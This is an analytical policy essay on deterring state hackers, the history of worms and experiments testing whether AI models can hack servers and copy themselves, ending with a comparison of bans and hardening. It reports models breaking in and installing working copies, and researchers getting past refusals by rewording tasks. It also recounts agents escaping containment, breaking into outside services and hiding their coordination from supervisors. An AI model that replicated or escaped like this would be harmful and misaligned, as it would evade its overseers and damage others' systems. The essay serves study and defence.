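Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, said in March 2018 that charges against Iranian hackers would deter others. Some members of Congress doubted this and argued that American responses had so far had little deterrent effect, according to Nextgov's *The Big Message in the Iranian Cyber Indictments* (2018).

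Supporters of indictments can point to China's agreement in September 2015 not to steal companies' secrets, which came after the United States charged five Chinese army officers with such theft in 2014. Hinck and Maurer think the charges contributed to the pressure on China, and the RUSI taskforce also credited the threat of wider economic measures. Critics can respond that the agreement had broken down by late 2018.

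Hinck and Maurer examined their 24 cases country by country, looking at what prosecutors alleged, which other measures accompanied the charges and how each government reacted. They concluded that charges did not seem to harm governments enough to make them stop. They still favoured what they called "persistent enforcement", modelled on work against organised crime, in which police reduce the gains from crime without expecting to end it. Because they had no comparison group, they could show that hacking continued after charges, but not how much there would have been without them.

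Hurel and Mott (2025) reviewed existing evidence and consulted experts for *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*. They found it unclear whether deterrence measures had reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. This is hard to measure partly because spies try to hide successful operations, so a fall in detected attacks may only mean that they have become more careful.

The critics also object that charges can reveal how American agencies gather intelligence, and that each new indictment may carry less weight if the previous ones had no visible result. Naming hackers can also provoke more hacking. Hinck and Maurer note that Russia responded to investigations of its athletes' doping and of the Salisbury poisoning by hacking the investigators. Charges may also be unfair to a programmer like Park, who may have had no real choice about his work and whose government might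 punish him for being identified.

Justice Department officials have defended indictments by arguing that leaving state hackers uncharged would signal that they could act with impunity. FDD's *Washington Uses Sanctions and Indictments Inconsistently When Combating Malicious Cyber Activity* (2020) argues that uneven use of sanctions and indictments may have weakened deterrence, because some attackers faced consequences and others did not. On this view, the policy has not been properly tested. But even with more consistent charges, most of the accused would remain beyond arrest.

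### Why has there been no second NotPetya?

No state has released another worm as damaging as NotPetya, but the timing doesn't fit well with punishment being the reason. According to the 2020 indictment, Unit 74455 disrupted thousands of computers used for the Winter Olympics on 9 February 2018 without causing a worldwide outbreak. That was six days before the American and British governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, and 32 months before the charges. The unit could therefore run a narrower attack before any of these penalties, although an attack on one event is easier to contain than one on a country's businesses.

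North Korea may also have changed its method simply because theft brought in more money. WannaCry's victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom. In December 2017, nine months before the charges against Park, North Korean hackers stole $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company, according to the 2021 indictment. A government that needs money would have good reason to prefer theft to another worm even if nobody had been charged.

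Fear of retaliation against Russia as a whole is a more plausible deterrent than fear of prison, because it affects the people who give the orders. None of the cases Hinck and Maurer studied named a high-ranking official. Britain did sanction three senior GRU leaders in July 2026, but that was nine years after NotPetya.

Luck may also explain much of the gap. WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on the same leak, so they are too little evidence to estimate how often state worms on this scale would normally appear. If such worms arrive independently and average one a decade, the chance of seeing none for nine years is about 41%. If they would otherwise average one every three years, the chance is only 5%, and something has probably held them back.

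## New worms and replicating AI in the laboratory, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. An attacker needed no password to exploit it, and Microsoft warned that a worm could use it to spread as WannaCry had. Such a worm seemed likely, but none appeared.

Governments handled BlueKeep differently from EternalBlue. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported the flaw to Microsoft instead of keeping it secret. Three weeks after the patch came out, the NSA publicly urged owners to install it. Microsoft also patched Windows XP at once, without waiting for an outbreak.

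Patching only partly explains why no worm followed. The security company BitSight counted about 970,000 vulnerable machines on the open internet at the end of May and about 805,000 a month later, still more than twice as many as Code Red had infected. But BlueKeep was hard to exploit reliably. A public exploit did not appear until September, nearly four months after the patch, and it often crashed the target. That autumn someone used it to install cryptocurrency miners. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, examined the code and found nothing to make it spread by itself. Fear of prison may have deterred other malware writers, but whoever installed the miners was evidently willing to break the law and may have had no use for a conspicuous worm.

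### Shai-Hulud and stolen publishing keys

A patch could completely fix BlueKeep, but by then many worms no longer depended on a single flaw. Conficker guessed passwords, Mirai tried factory-default ones, and NotPetya stole them from memory. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread without exploiting any software flaw. It moved through npm, the registry where programmers download JavaScript packages.

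When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the victim's packages and released them as updates, which other programmers then installed. Npm was working as designed, so there was no flaw to patch.

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. Because programmers everywhere download from npm, each removal protected all of them at once. GitHub also decided to replace long-lived publishing keys with ones that expire quickly, and set 9 December as the last day for the old kind. In late November, before that deadline, a second version of the worm infected roughly 800 packages and posted stolen data in more than 25,000 public code repositories on GitHub. If the worm could not steal anything useful, it tried to delete the user's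 files.

Shorter-lived keys give a thief less time, but a worm can use a key within minutes of finding it. In March 2026 another worm, CanisterWorm, spread through npm with stolen publishing keys, so the new rules had not stopped worms from spreading this way.

Police do not appear to have arrested anyone over Shai-Hulud. The worm posted its stolen data publicly, where anyone could read it, so its author did not need a mailbox like the one that helped police find Onel de Guzman.

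### Testing replication in parts

Shai-Hulud always looked for the same thing, and its author had to plan every step in advance. A worm carrying an AI model could instead examine each computer and work out a way in. Researchers have begun to test how close current models are to doing this, and to becoming replicating AI, a system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help.

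To copy itself, a language model has to transfer both the software that runs it and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A company such as OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models on its own servers. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the company that released it cannot switch off every copy.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can replicate themselves because the harm could range from that of a persistent spam program to costly cyberattacks, and might be hard to reverse. Its 2025 paper *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

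The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when Black and colleagues used only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

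The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of passing. The stages also have to work in sequence. If each of four stages has a 50% chance of success, all four succeed only about 6% of the time.

### Palisade's test: from break-in to working copy

Other researchers had already shown that an open-weight model could copy itself in 70% of attempts if they gave it access to the target. In 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested whether a model could also gain that access itself. They put a web application with one easy flaw on a server, told the model to break in and install a working copy of itself, and then left it alone (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

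The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 6% to 81% between versions released nine months apart. Air and colleagues had the Claude models install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves, because Claude's weights were on Anthropic's servers. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy | The same, counting refusals as failures |
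|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The published percentages exclude runs in which a model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, since users can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse, and Air and colleagues could often get past refusals by describing the task differently. But counting those runs as failures greatly lowers the success rate of some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it accepted and 15% of all runs.

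The Claude models' success rate rose mostly because they became much better at installing a complicated program on an unfamiliar computer. Opus 4 took over the server every time but transferred the weights in only eight of 36 runs, whereas Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35. The flaw was so easy to exploit that the test reveals little about whether the models also became better at breaking in.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and, given one instruction, spread in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped it.

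That run shows that a chain is possible but does not establish that it is reliable. When Air and colleagues repeatedly tested a version in which the model had to start the next attack itself, only 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy. A worm with that 6% success rate could still grow if each copy could keep trying, but each success would take about 16 attempts, which might attract attention.

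### Would anyone notice?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thinks Palisade's targets were too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be very easy to notice.

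Air and colleagues concede much of the first point. Their servers had no firewall for web traffic and no system to detect intruders, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They also told the model which server to attack. On the internet, the model would first have to find a vulnerable machine powerful enough to run it. They think finding one is probably the main obstacle.

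On detection, they reply that large transfers are routine on servers used for AI, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company needs ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of every kind, including those that produce little traffic. Moving Qwen's 119 gigabytes within an hour would take more than 260 megabits per second, which many offices would notice. But an office computer could not run the model. The machines that could are mostly in data centres, where such traffic is common, so O'Reilly's objection is weakest for the most likely targets.

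The largest AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

### Toronto: 33 computers for seven days

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built at the University of Toronto. When the worm reached a computer with a suitable graphics processor, it installed an open-weight model there. Copies on machines too weak to run a model, such as internet-connected appliances, sent their queries to that one.

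The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and the software of smaller devices. They had planted common weaknesses on the machines but gave the worm no list of them. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

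Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the number of exploited machines divided by the number of weaknesses the worm identified.

Growing from one infected machine to about 20 takes a little over four doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 39 hours on average. Growth was probably faster at first, since the network had only 33 machines and fewer were left to infect as the worm spread. Even so, the worm spread far more slowly than Conficker, whose infections doubled at least every three hours on the day it appeared.

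Guan and colleagues write that patching the fixed set of flaws that a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. NotPetya is an exception, but its creators had still chosen its methods beforehand. The Toronto worm, however, could try something else when an attack failed, so closing one opening did not protect a machine that had another.

The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the published security notices. Owners of computers vulnerable to BlueKeep had nearly four months before a public exploit came out. If a worm can write an exploit as soon as a notice appears, owners lose much of that time. BlueKeep was unusually difficult to exploit, though, so success with these three flaws does not mean that the worm could have exploited it.

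The researchers themselves put weaknesses on the machines, so the 62% figure does not estimate how many computers such a worm would infect on a real network. But they also deliberately limited the worm's abilities. It made no attempt to hide, and they left out improvements that would mainly have helped conceal it. They also kept the code private and omitted details from the paper, which they released while it was still under peer review.

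Guan and colleagues point out that the worm has no central server to take down and that no AI company could cut it off. However, weak devices depend on the machines running the model, and a weak device that lost contact with all of them could no longer work out new attacks.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Both worms needed expensive graphics processors, which most computers lack. On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a model could live on cheap household devices instead. The two researchers, who work at Anthropic, ran separate tests of different steps:

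1. They connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran one open-weight model across all of them. Gemma4-26B has 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), too many for one box. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so this is slower than most people type.
2. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set up another small model on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight.
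3. They let a much larger model, GLM-5.2, spread across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The third result attracted the most attention, but GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the model, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server because the simulated devices could not hold it. GLM-5.2 installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. Zhou and Freeman had also left a debugging feature open on every device, so GLM-5.2 did not have to find a way in. Kimwolf had used the same kind of opening on real TV boxes.

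None of the other open-weight models tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The small models could ask a larger one for help but did not use that option effectively. The models closest to fitting on the devices could not complete the task, so completing it required a model too big for the devices. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown an autonomous AI spreading across real household devices.

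In another test, small models did improve when each copy left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An ordinary worm repeats the same mistake in every copy, as the first version of Code Red did when each copy tried the same list of addresses.

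### Days to make each copy

Zhou and Freeman estimate that at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that even at 28 hours per device, infecting two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf did, would take some 6,300 years of work.

The copies would share the work, so going from one device to two million would take 21 doublings. At 28 hours per doubling, that is about three and a half weeks, and at 150 hours it is a little over four months. These are best cases because they assume that every attempt succeeds, breaking in takes no time and there are always more vulnerable devices. Gemma4-26B would also have to take over 15 boxes for each new copy of itself.

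The resulting network would not have much computing power. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma4-26B, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman calculate that the whole network would have the capacity of only about 40 H100s, a type of processor that AI data centres use by the thousand. Like Kimwolf, a botnet of that size would be more dangerous for the traffic it could send than for the AI models it could run.

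Defenders also have a chance to contain a slow worm, which they never had with Slammer. According to the iXBT article, providers who isolated infected customers cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. That figure cannot apply to the whole botnet, which shrank much more slowly, but it suggests what a determined provider can do. At that rate, half the infections would disappear in just under four days. A worm that doubled every 28 hours would still outgrow the clean-up, but one that doubled every 150 hours would shrink.

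The amount of data the worm moves might also reveal it. Tom's Hardware argues that moving several gigabytes to each device, and then passing messages between devices that share a model, would make the worm very easy to detect. Zhou and Freeman answer that an infected device could download the weights from a public website, and that not every device would need a model. Either choice would reduce the traffic between victims. But if the worm relied on one website, that website's owner could interrupt it, much as npm's owner could remove infected packages.

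### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. They think small models that can spread by carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. They base the 2026 estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general AI tests.

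A model could match GLM-5.2 on that index and still be worse at setting up software on an unfamiliar device. It would also remain slow, and it would still have to break into devices that nobody had left open. The forecast therefore concerns when small models might pass a simplified test, which could happen well before a worm works outside the laboratory. No published result appears to have confirmed the forecast.

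In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or sooner, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The October tests fall far short of demonstrating that capability.

Ciaran Martin, who ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it reported BlueKeep, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and its tests used open-weight models that compete with them.

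Martin's summary fits the TV-box test but leaves out the trials with GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman claim less than the headlines suggested. They say that a replicator on household devices might be slow, and in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* they describe one possible form as a "digital slime mold". They are unsure what form replication will take, and mention a model that breaks into data centres as another possibility. They advise making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that nobody can fully remove.

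Michael Bailey, who helped write the 2017 study of Mirai, takes the risk more seriously than Martin but doubts it is new. He says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although somebody had to adapt it to each new type of processor. He says AI could take over that work, but he did not find Anthropic's demonstration compelling, partly because the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than produce new kinds of attack.

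If Bailey is right, the first AI worms may look much like existing ones. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that runs ordinary code for routine work and uses a model only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm would avoid most of the delay that Zhou and Freeman measured and would not need a model on every device.

Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about self-replicating models around the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic. He added that Anthropic's staff probably know more about the latest research than he does. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University would not put a number on the chance of AI spreading by itself. She told Geo News that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

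## Banning replicating AI or hardening against it

Scientists called for a ban on replicating AI two years before Palisade's test, in which models broke into a server and installed working copies of themselves. Governments could instead leave the law as it is and concentrate on securing the machines such an AI would need. The history of worms is relevant to both options. The proposed bans differ in what they forbid, and some would not cover people who release worms on purpose.

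### What the proposals forbid

In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI. The group included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under its first rule, an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global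 markets.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, asking governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers' account of the following months lists workshops, meetings with diplomats and declarations of support, but no draft treaty.

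Both rules depend on human approval, but a criminal who orders a model to spread has approved the copying himself, so neither rule clearly covers him. World Economic Forum (2025) uses the phrase "unauthorized self-replication", which leaves open whose authorization counts. Computer-crime law already depends on whether the owner of the machine gave permission, and a ban meant to stop worms would need the same test.

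Both rules also forbid an ability, whereas the law used to convict Robert Morris forbids an act. Regulators could enforce a ban on the ability before anything went wrong. But a model copies itself by moving files to another computer and installing software there, which system administrators do routinely. Some open-weight models can already do this. Regulators would have to decide how difficult a test to use and how well a model must perform on it to be illegal.

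The American bills of 2026 mostly target things other than self-replicating AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate a ban on superintelligent AI, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. It mentions systems that evade shutdown or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, but not systems that copy themselves. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have.

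Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two narrower bills. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut their systems down. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and in November Casar said he wanted a narrower bill against self-improvement in the next Congress.

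AI companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on replication. Air and colleagues reported in May 2026 that it no longer triggers stricter safeguards at Anthropic or holds up releases at OpenAI. Anthropic had already downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024. The organisers of the Global Call cite both companies' frameworks as evidence that red lines are already in use, but replication is a poor example of one. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed the call, but it didn't commit them to a red line on replication.

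### Three actors and four tools

A licensed laboratory, a criminal with an open-weight model and a state agency would each respond differently to a ban. The table compares how criminal law, hardening, takedowns and pre-release controls would affect each of them. Pre-release controls include licensing, safety tests and limits on publishing weights or buying powerful processors.

| Actor | Tool | What the worm record predicts | What may differ with AI |
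|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Criminal law | Police can easily find the people responsible | Perhaps nobody intended the act |
| Laboratory | Control before release | No precedent, since nobody licensed worm authors | Few companies train the best models, so inspectors know where to go |
| Laboratory | Hardening | Limits the damage from an accident | An escaped model could try many openings |
| Laboratory | Takedown | Works on servers the company controls | Copies elsewhere would not need those servers |
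| Criminal | Criminal law | Punishes some authors, usually after the worm has spread | A slow worm gives police more time |
| Criminal | Control before release | Fails once the code is public, as with Mirai | Developers can still withhold stronger models |
| Criminal | Hardening | Works wherever the author lives | One patch is not enough, but large models can run on few machines |
| Criminal | Takedown | Often brings only temporary relief | There may be no command server to seize |
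| State | Criminal law | Almost no arrests | Little |
| State | Control before release | Agencies keep and use their own secret tools | Other countries may be able to withhold processors |
| State | Hardening | Works less well against secret flaws | AI may help defenders find those flaws sooner |
| State | Takedown | The people responsible can rebuild | The state may be unable to stop its own copies |

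A criminal could afford to launch the worm. According to Air and colleagues, he could rent the two processors that Qwen3.5-122B needs for $5 to $8 an hour, or one processor for a smaller model for $1 to $2 an hour. The worm would then run on its victims' hardware, so further infections would cost him nothing.

But a worm that runs on a large model would still have to find machines with powerful graphics processors, while Slammer could run on any vulnerable SQL server. Most of those machines belong to cloud companies, universities and other large organisations. A government could require these owners to separate their servers from the open internet and watch for unfamiliar models, whereas in 2003 it would have had to persuade millions of people with home computers. This advantage will shrink as capable models become smaller, and Air and colleagues say the two smaller Qwen models that completed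 their test are already small enough for consumer graphics cards.

A takedown would be harder against a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built in Toronto, which had no central server and reached as many as seven generations of copies in a week. A shutdown switch like the one the AI Kill Switch Act requires would help with a model on its developer's servers, but would not affect a copy that a criminal had downloaded and altered. Some replicating systems might still rely on a central site. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the model downloaded weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although nobody had suggested it. The site's operators could block such downloads, but the model could go back to copying the files directly.

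State agencies would have the best tools and the least fear of prison, but they would also have a reason to avoid self-replicating AI. NotPetya's developers chose its methods in advance and still misjudged where it would spread. A system that invents its own methods would be harder to predict. An agency could tell it to spare certain countries, much as Conficker was written to skip computers with Ukrainian keyboards, but would have to rely on the model to recognise them. Russia has mostly used more selective wipers since 2022, which suggests that control over the target matters to it.

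### A worm that doubles every three days

Suppose a worm carrying a small AI model starts on one household device and its infections double every three days, a rate between the fastest and slowest estimates from Anthropic's tests. If tens of millions of devices are within reach, so the worm doesn't run short of targets, it would reach two million infections after 21 doublings, or about 63 days.

If manufacturers and internet providers secure half of those devices, each copy finds new victims half as fast. The doubling time rises to six days, and the worm takes about 126 days to infect two million.

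Cleaning infected devices also slows the worm. Its daily growth rate is roughly:

growth rate = 0.69 / doubling time in days − share of infected devices cleaned per day

With a three-day doubling time, the first term is 0.23. If 1,000 devices are infected, the worm adds new ones at a rate of about 230 a day, so the total falls only if owners clean more than about 23% of infected devices a day.

| Defence | Doubling time | Time to infect two million |
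|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 63 days |
| Half the devices secured | 6 days | 126 days |
| 10% of infected devices cleaned per day | 5.3 days | 111 days |
| Half secured and 10% cleaned per day | 45 days | about two and a half years |
| More than 23% cleaned per day | None | Never |

Securing devices and cleaning infected ones achieve much more together than either does alone. If half the devices are secure, the share of infections that must be cleaned each day to stop the worm in the example also halves, to about 12%. Providers who isolated customers infected with Mirai cleaned about 18% of infections a day, which would stop the worm only if some devices, such as half of them, were already secure. Conficker's victims cleaned only about 0.1% a day in the median country, so relying on owners to clean their own devices would have almost no effect.

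The worm would also be easy to overlook at first. It would infect only about 1,000 devices in the first 30 days but about a million by day 60. To make an arrest after a week, as in the Sasser case, someone would have to notice the worm when it had infected only about five devices. Even after the arrest, the copies would keep spreading unless the worm's author could tell police how to stop them.

A ban that deterred nine out of ten worm authors would not slow the tenth author's worm. If he started with 1,000 already hijacked devices, he could skip the first month of its spread.

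### Whom to punish when nobody intended the act

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents acknowledged in messages to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide their coordination. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Models from Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems after tests meant to contain them.

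Neither outlet reports that OpenAI's agents installed copies of themselves at Hugging Face, so a ban limited to replication might not have applied. But a laboratory could lose control of a replicating system in much the same way. The evidence is mixed on whether models would copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

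Existing American law fits such an accident badly. Morris was guilty because he meant to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to damage them. An engineer who starts a test on a network he believes is isolated doesn't intend to enter anyone else's computers or damage them. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and deleting it would be more a safety measure than a punishment.

The Sanders and Casar bill would reach further because its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Tom's Guide reports that the penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. In early July, a manager might plausibly have said that he had not foreseen a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. That defence would be much weaker for anyone who ran another powerful model without better isolation after several companies had acknowledged similar incidents.

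A law could also punish the choices a laboratory makes before an accident, such as connecting a dangerous test to the internet or ignoring signs that a model has escaped. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, and the company would know its duties in advance. Fines or the loss of a licence could apply even without proof of recklessness.

The "corporate death penalty" has the problem Stigler described with uniform punishments. A company that expected to be dissolved over a small violation would have little legal reason to prevent a larger one, and good reason to hide both. Some of the companies that Pompon studied destroyed evidence of malware attacks even though they were the victims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publicly acknowledged their incidents, and regulators would lose such disclosures if an admission could get a company dissolved. Lower penalties for prompt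 reporting would reduce this risk.

### Would governments exempt themselves?

American computer-crime law already exempts authorized intelligence work. The two main red lines might not need such an exemption, since an officer could give the "explicit human approval" they require. Under that wording, a state could build a worm with an AI model inside without breaking the rule.

Sanders and Casar's summary applies their ban to any "person or entity" and mentions no exception for intelligence agencies, although the bill itself may contain one. Passing the bill would also require a government willing to restrain itself. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, so his remark is little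 evidence of his views on replication, but it gives no reason to think he would accept limits on American agencies.

The organisers of the Global Call reply that rival governments have given up weapons before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. They propose a similar inspection body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could visit large data centres, but Qwen3.5-122B's 119 gigabytes of weights fit on a portable drive. A government could hide a copy far more easily than a chemical weapons plant.

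The organisers also point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which went ahead although the largest military powers refused to join. A similar treaty on replicating AI could bind companies in the countries that signed and make release less respectable elsewhere, but it would not cover the agencies most able to build a dangerous worm. Those agencies would have to hold back out of self-interest, and they have some reason to, since NotPetya also hit Russian companies.

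### The case for prohibition first

Mirai and EternalBlue are good arguments for acting before release, because nobody could withdraw either program once it was public, and the same is true of an open-weight model. Only a limited number of companies can train the most capable models today, and the threat of punishment should work best on organizations like these, which have offices, bank accounts and employees who fear prison. Hardening is slower. WannaCry infected English hospitals that still had not installed Microsoft's patch two months after its release.

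The models in the replication tests are already public, and a ban would not remove them from the computers of people who had downloaded them. Anyone willing to release a worm is already willing to break the law. Owners of better models may not hold their lead for long. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released two months before the results came out.

Supporters of a ban can accept this and still want to keep stronger models from following. The public models succeeded against easy targets, often after several failures, and a worm built on one of them would probably be clumsy. If licensing delayed better open-weight models by even a year, defenders would have that year to prepare. The delay would depend on developers in several countries, above all the United States and China. There is some interest in both countries. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the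 GLM-5.2 model used in Anthropic's household-device test, has also signed the Global Call, but signing a general appeal is much easier than withholding a product.

### The case for hardening first

A firewall works regardless of where a worm's author lives, and it works when there is no author to arrest. Hardening also doesn't require anyone to agree on a definition of replication or prove that a model met it. It would be worth the money even if AI worms never appeared, because the same measures stop ordinary malware. For example, switching off the debugging feature on cheap TV boxes would close Kimwolf's main way in and also block an AI worm that tried the same route.

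An adaptive worm weakens this case because it can exploit more than one flaw. Suppose a computer has five separate flaws, and the owner has an 80% chance of fixing each one. The computer is safe 80% of the time against a worm that uses only one of them, but only 33% of the time against a worm that can use any of the five.

Better automation would recover much of that protection. If automatic updates and safer defaults raised the chance of closing each opening to 95%, the computer would be safe from the adaptive worm 77% of the time. Some measures also work against many openings at once, because a worm cannot exploit any flaw on a machine it cannot contact. Guan and colleagues recommend network isolation and "zero trust", an approach in which a computer checks every request instead of trusting whatever comes from inside its own network. They also suggest adapting their worm to find weaknesses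 and patch them. Defenders could then search for flaws as persistently as the attacker, with permission to fix them. But owners would have to buy and install these defenses, including the owners who ignored warnings about Code Red and Conficker, unless manufacturers and providers did it for them.

### The case for doing both

Licensing and hardening each cover people the other misses. Licensing applies to laboratories before a release, and hardening limits what criminals and foreign agencies can do afterwards. The law can also bring about hardening, as Katyal argued. For example, Britain's ban on easily guessed factory passwords puts a duty on manufacturers, who are much easier to find than the author of a botnet. Courts can also authorise takedowns and the removal of malware from other people's computers. As the worm example shows, faster clean-up helps a lot once many devices are secure.

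The two policies can conflict, though. Defenders need capable models to search their own systems, and researchers need to build replicating AI to learn how to stop it. A ban on any system able to copy itself could criminalise the people who ran the Toronto and Palisade experiments. It could also take open-weight models away from small organisations that cannot afford a commercial service, while people who release worms keep the copies they have already downloaded. Lawmakers might then treat the ban as the solution and spend less on security.

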